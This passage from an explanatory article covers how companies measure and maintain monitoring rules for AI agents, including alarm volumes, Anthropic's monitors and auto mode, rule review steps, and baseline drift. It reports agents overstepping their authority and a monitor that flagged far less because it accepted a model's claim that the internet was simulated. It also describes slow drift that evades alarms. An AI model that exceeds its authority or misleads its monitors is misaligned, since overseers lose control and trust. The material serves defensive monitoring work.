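A company can estimate this overlap by counting how many known-good agents trigger both rules in each pair. If two independent rules each fire on 1% of these agents, both should fire on one in 10,000. If both instead fire on one in 200, multiplying their ratios would exaggerate the evidence fiftyfold.

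### How many alarms a team can review

A rule that fires on a small share of actions can still overwhelm a security team. A thousand agents that each make 500 tool calls a day produce half a million calls. If 0.02% of them trigger a rule, the team gets 100 alarms, which one person can review in a working day at five minutes each. If 2% do, the team gets 10,000 alarms and needs more than 100 people to review them in a day.

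AI makes much larger reviews possible. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 380 working years. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

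AI review can also be more consistent than human review. In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The rate at which testers stopped the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own code.

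Cheaper review lets a team investigate more alarms, but it doesn't add evidence about any of them. Reading the log from the developer's Mac faster, for example, would not have shown which of the two explanations was right. An AI reviewer can also misinterpret the evidence. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

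Even AI companies have to choose what to review. According to an analysis of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026), one of the company's monitors covers 25% of the impactful tool calls by common coding agents inside Anthropic but only 0.02% of some other internal traffic. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves a manageable 50 or so agent runs a week for people to read. However, a single harmful action in the least-monitored traffic has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching the monitor.

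### Why published error rates are not enough

A company can't assume a monitor will perform as well on its own agents as it did in a published test. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. At that threshold, a hijacked run is about four times as likely as a normal run to trigger an alarm, so precision would be about 80% in a test where half the runs were attacks.

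Measured precision also depends on how many of the honest runs in the test are difficult cases that resemble attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues varied that number, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% at the same 2% attack rate.

Results for Claude Code's auto mode vary even more. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 200. At half a million calls a day, the system would still wrongly block 2,000 actions daily.

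A later stress test used 128 scenarios that varied the possible damage and other factors. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio was 0.96, so a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. The stress test concentrated on doubtful commands, while most real ones are presumably routine. A company whose agents often do borderline work might get results closer to those of the stress test.

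### When to narrow or retire a rule

Since a rule's value depends on what local agents do, a company has to measure it repeatedly. A review every three months, and after any major change to a popular agent, could follow these steps:

1. Choose agents whose recent work somebody has checked, and count how many trigger the rule. This gives the false positive rate.
2. Replay recorded attacks or stage new ones in a test environment, and count how many trigger the rule. This gives the true positive rate.
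3. Divide the second rate by the first to get the likelihood ratio.
4. Compare the ratio with a threshold set in advance, and keep, narrow or retire the rule.
5. Record the reason for any exemption and the date of its next review.

The threshold depends on the base rate and the precision the team needs. If one agent in 10,000 is misused and analysts will accept one correct alarm in 20, a rule needs a likelihood ratio of about 526 to raise an alarm on its own. A weaker rule can still contribute to a combined score. The table shows a hypothetical rule at a company that retires any rule with a ratio below 5.

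| Review | Test attacks that trigger the rule | Known-good agents that trigger it | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | Keep |
| Second | 80% | 0.5% | 160 | Narrow |
| After narrowing | 72% | 0.1% | 720 | Keep |
| Third | 72% | 4% | 18 | Use only in combination |
| Fourth | 72% | 24% | 3 | Retire |

Narrowing the rule lets through some attacks it used to catch, so the team has to measure the detection and false-alert rates again. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) gives an example of useful narrowing. Its monitor had been treating automatic status messages from the agent's software as if the user had typed them. Skipping those messages removed an estimated 80% of false alerts. If the monitor still caught every problem it had caught before, its likelihood ratio rose fivefold.

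Small samples can make a rule look better than it is. If none of 1,000 known-good agents trigger it, the true false positive rate could still be about 0.3%. With a true positive rate of 80%, the likelihood ratio might then be as low as 267, half the ratio needed for the rule to raise an alarm on its own.

The counts also depend on reviewers' judgements. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. A second person should therefore check a sample of dismissed alarms before the team uses them to justify an exemption.

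Testing detection rules with known attacks matters because a rule that raises no alerts may be broken. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting disabled safety filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also disabled logging, so no flagged conversations reached reviewers. Regular tests with a harmless imitation of a forbidden request could have revealed the fault much sooner.

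### Baselines that drift

The baseline for an agent's normal behavior has to change as its work changes, or it will produce more and more false alarms. But a baseline that updates automatically can also come to treat abuse as normal. Suppose an agent normally reads 100 customer records a day, and an alarm fires if it reads 50% more than it did the week before. If the number grows by 5% a week, the alarm never fires, and after a year the agent is reading more than 1,200 records a day. The increase might come from business growth or from an attacker who is stealing data and raising the volume slowly enough to avoid the alarm.

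Comparing current activity with an older, fixed baseline would reveal the twelvefold increase, and somebody could then check whether the agent's work explained it. The company can also add only checked runs to the baseline, as Naagarajan and Streif did by using only runs that had succeeded. Both steps take staff time, but they prevent a gradual change from being treated as normal without anybody's approval.

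*MCPShield* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the outside tools that agents use, compares a tool's recent behaviour with its behaviour in a baseline period. An AI model scores the difference from 1 to 5 and is told that "changes alone are not malicious". It may give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The description does not automatically change as the tool's behaviour drifts, but the tool's owner may gradually change it too, so the company using the tool should keep the version it originally approved.

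Classifiers trained on old data have a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues cite research on malware detection showing that biased splits of training and test data inflate the results, and that detectors get worse as the data change. One remedy in this research is to leave cases unclassified when they have drifted too far from the training data.

For agents, Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors reversed when fewer than about half of tool calls involved tools from the training data, so the detector that was best on familiar tools was no longer the best. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed the reversal. The share of calls to familiar tools is easy to measure, so a company can track it in its own logs and retest its monitors when agents start using many new tools, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

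### What happened to the browser padlock

Signals of trust can lose their value too. The padlock that browsers used to show beside a web address meant only that the connection was encrypted. Anderson reports in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* that about 80% of people in a 2017 survey believed it showed that a site was legitimate or safe.

Phishing sites rarely had padlocks at first, so the padlock was some evidence of honesty. Its likelihood ratio in favour of an honest site is the share of honest sites with a padlock divided by the share of phishing sites with one. The table assumes that every honest site had a padlock, which gives the highest value the ratio could have had.

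| Period | Phishing sites with a padlock | Highest possible likelihood ratio for honesty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | About 5% | 20 | Anderson |
| Late 2017 | About 25% | 4 | Anderson |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% | 2.0 | Anderson |
| End of 2019 | 74% | 1.4 | APWG |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | About 84% | 1.2 | Mimecast |

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2019* (2020) warned that users could not rely on encryption alone to judge whether a site was safe. The padlock no longer distinguished honest sites from dishonest ones, even though the encryption still worked, because criminals could get it as easily as anyone else. Mimecast's *Encryption Is No Longer the Hallmark of A Secure Webpage* notes that 89% of the phishers' certificates were of a type that checks only whether the applicant controls the domain. Such certificates are available free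 and without proof of identity.

The signatures that some AI agents attach to their web requests have the same limitation, because criminals can sign their requests too. If 2% of abusive visits carry a valid signature, an honest visit is at most 50 times as likely as an abusive one to carry one. If 60% do, an honest visit is at most 1.67 times as likely.

Trusted software on workplace computers needs the same scrutiny. A company that exempts a signed coding agent from some of its rules assumes that intruders rarely use that agent. At each review, it can test this assumption by calculating the share of its confirmed incidents that involved the agent, and withdraw the exemption if that share exceeds a limit set in advance.
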